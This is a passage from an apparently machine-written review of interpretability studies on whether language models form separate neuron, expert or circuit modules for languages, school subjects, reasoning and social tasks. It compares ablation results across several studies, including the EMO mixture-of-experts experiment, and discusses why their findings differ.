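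The subjects were much less separate. Accuracy fell by an average of 12 to 18 points on the same subject and 3 to 8 points on other subjects. The paper calls this pattern flat and says that the ratio between the two averages is never above 2.4, but its own figures contradict that. The lowest average drop on other subjects is 3.1 points, and no model's average on the same subject is below 12.1, so one model must have a ratio of at least

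12.1 / 3.1 = 3.9

The subjects therefore seem to have partly separate neurons.

The lists of neurons hardly overlapped for either set of domains. The highest overlap was 0.3% between languages and 1.6% between subjects, compared with about 1.0% for random lists of the same length. But a neuron's four shares have to add up to 100%, so a neuron with a high share for one domain is unlikely to be on another domain's list. Attribution scores don't have this constraint, so low overlap is more informative in Han and colleagues' study. Even so, the subjects had separate lists without cleanly separate functions.

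*Decodable But Not Detachable* attributes the difference to how finely the training data are divided. Chinese and English texts use mostly different tokens, so learning to predict Chinese may leave the neurons used for English largely unchanged. Biology and physics texts share most of their English vocabulary and grammar, so they train many of the same neurons. On this view, separate neurons form only when the training texts already use mostly separate tokens.

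This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training models on data divided differently. The measure also changes in this comparison, from loss on running text to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The Chinese neurons may mainly process and produce Chinese characters, in which case they would result from the materials as much as from competence.

The results on arithmetic word problems are harder to explain by vocabulary alone. The problems were in English, but zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. Zeroing the English neurons lowered it by 13 points in one model and hardly changed it in the other two. This supports Han and colleagues' decision to put arithmetic and code in one domain. However, the test used only 150 problems, and the numbers and operators that code shares with arithmetic could explain part of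 the result.

### Two mixtures of experts

If separate modules make a model more competent, training a model to have them should improve its scores. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Each model has 14 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, which are small feed-forward networks, and a router chooses eight of them for each token.

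In the standard model, each token's choice is independent. In EMO, the tokens of a document have to share a pool of experts:

1. The router computes a probability for each expert at each token.
2. It averages these probabilities over the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages as the pool.
3. Each token chooses its eight experts from that pool.

The size of the pool varies randomly between documents, so that the model doesn't depend on one size. The training data have no topic labels. But most documents stay on one topic, so sharing a pool encourages groups of experts to specialise in topics.

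To test for modularity, Wang and colleagues kept only the experts most relevant to an area of MMLU or MMLU-Pro, such as physics or history, and removed the rest:

| | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice benchmarks | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Five benchmarks with written answers | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3% | 18.5% |
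| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| Drop when keeping 25% of experts | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| Drop when keeping 12.5% of experts | about 15 points | about 3 points |

A 15-point drop from 42.4% on MMLU would leave the standard model barely above guessing. Its experts tend to specialise in kinds of words, such as prepositions or definite articles, which occur in text on every subject. EMO's experts specialise in topics such as health or US politics.

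Wang and colleagues consider the full models equally good, although EMO is slightly worse on four of the five measures. Its modularity does not visibly improve accuracy and may slightly reduce it. This is evidence against the idea that models need separate modules to avoid interference between tasks, at least at this size.

However, the units in this study are experts, and each expert contains many neurons. The standard model's physics neurons might be scattered across all its experts, in which case removing most of the experts would remove most of those neurons. Zhou and colleagues found that neuron lists in other mixture-of-experts models were specific to a domain even after accounting for which experts the neurons belonged to. The standard model may therefore still have modules made of neurons, even though it has none made of experts.

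### Grammar, reasoning and social tasks in ordinary models

Hanna and colleagues chose tasks that their five models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, could do well. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections between components, called a circuit, that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when everything outside it received activations from an altered input.

The median overlap between two tasks on linguistic form was 15%, only 1.4 times the 11% between a task on form and one that needs reasoning or knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit for arithmetic did not overlap especially much with the circuit for choosing a later year, although both tasks involve numbers. If formal reasoning were a single module, we might expect more overlap.

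A second measure gave a clearer separation. Hanna and colleagues used the circuit for one task to perform another, and measured how much of the full model's performance it recovered. The median was 11% between two tasks on form, 14% between two tasks that need reasoning or knowledge, and 1% or 5% between the two kinds of task, depending on the direction. Overlap gives every connection the same weight, but performance depends more on the important ones, so a circuit can recover some performance on another task even if the two tasks' circuits share few connections. Still, 11% is far below what we would expect if a single mechanism handled language.

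*The LLM Language Network* reports a more uneven pattern in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers found language units by comparing activations on 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. For reasoning, they compared hard and easy arithmetic. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs or maps.

Reasoning units counted as specialised if ablating them did the most harm on the hardest mathematics problems. The researchers found no such units in seven models and no specialised social units in six. These models may use shared units for these abilities, or the comparisons may have selected the wrong units. Some of the models may also be poor at the tasks, in which case their lack of specialised units would be consistent with competence being necessary for specialisation.

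Even the language units weren't a module in the strongest sense, since a model without them could no longer understand any question in words. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the selection method may be responsible. A few units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, so a method that compares activations is likely to select them. Setting these units to zero can disrupt almost everything a model does. *Decodable But Not Detachable* excludes the most active 0.1% of neurons for a similar reason. In Han and colleagues' study, by contrast, ablating language neurons lowered performance on other domains by only half a point.

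### Why the results differ

| Study | Parameters | Units | Basis for selecting them | Share selected | What was separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 24 to 123 billion | feed-forward neurons | effect on the choice between two answers | 0.1% | language, formal and physical reasoning; social reasoning less clearly |
| *Decodable But Not Detachable* | 1.5 to 7 billion | feed-forward neurons | share of activation | 2% | languages and code; subjects only partly |
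| Hanna and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion | connections | effect on the answer | about 1% to 3% | linguistic form, in performance but hardly in overlap |
| *The LLM Language Network* | up to 13 billion | entries in token vectors | difference in activation | 1% | language; reasoning and social units only in some models |

Model size may explain part of the difference, because the six models with the clearest modules are also the largest. But size can't explain why the other three studies got different results from one another, since they all tested a version of Mistral 7B. One study found highly specialised Chinese neurons, another found no neurons that strongly preferred a school subject, and the third found specialised units for social reasoning. The result must depend heavily on the domains and the method.

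The number of selected neurons also affects how separate the tasks appear. Han and colleagues' within/cross ratio falls to 1.4 when each list contains 5% of the neurons. Hanna and colleagues needed much larger sets when they repeated their analysis with single entries in component outputs, because a circuit has to be sufficient for the task. A small specialised group can exist within a large shared network, and a method that selects only the highest-scoring neurons will mostly find that group.

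Attribution patching on minimal pairs also leaves out neurons that respond the same way to both versions of a question, even if many domains depend on them. Measures based on overall activation can include such neurons, and ablating them harms every domain that uses them. So Han and colleagues could be right that the neurons that distinguish answers are largely separate, even if most of the processing is shared.

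The form of the answers can make domains look more or less separate. In a pilot experiment for *Decodable But Not Detachable*, activations at the last token of multiple-choice prompts grouped by the letter the model was about to choose, not by the content of the question, so the researchers removed the answer options before measuring activations. Shared answer letters would make exam subjects look alike, whereas the answer words in Han and colleagues' tasks, such as "floats" or "joyful", may make their domains look distinct.

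Running the 46 tasks on Mistral 7B would help separate these explanations. Researchers could keep the tasks the model solves and select neurons both by attribution and by share of activation. If attribution produced clear clusters and share of activation didn't, the method would be the main reason for the disagreement. If neither produced clusters, size would be a more likely reason.

### Is competence sufficient, necessary or neither?

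The tanh networks show that competence isn't sufficient for neuron-level modularity. The evidence from language models is less decisive, because nobody has reported a large model that solves most of the 46 tasks but has no clusters under Han and colleagues' method. All six models they tested have clusters, but all six are transformers trained to predict the next token in large collections of text. Competence may usually come with some neuron-level modularity in such models without guaranteeing it in others.

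We don't yet know whether a model must be competent at a task to have a separate module for it. EMO solves only 12% of the arithmetic word problems and gets 42.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25%, yet its experts are much easier to separate than those of a standard model with similar scores. This difference comes from the routing constraint rather than greater ability. But EMO has some competence in these subjects, so it doesn't prove that a model can have a module for something it can't do at all.

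The answer also depends on what counts as competence. A model that had read a lot of Chinese might have separate neurons for predicting Chinese text long before it could answer a physics question in Chinese. To have those neurons, the model would need to be good at predicting Chinese text but not at answering physics questions.

These exceptions strengthen the objection that GPT-2's weak reasoning clusters may come from its design or training. Whether equally capable networks have separate modules can depend on their activation function or routing rule.
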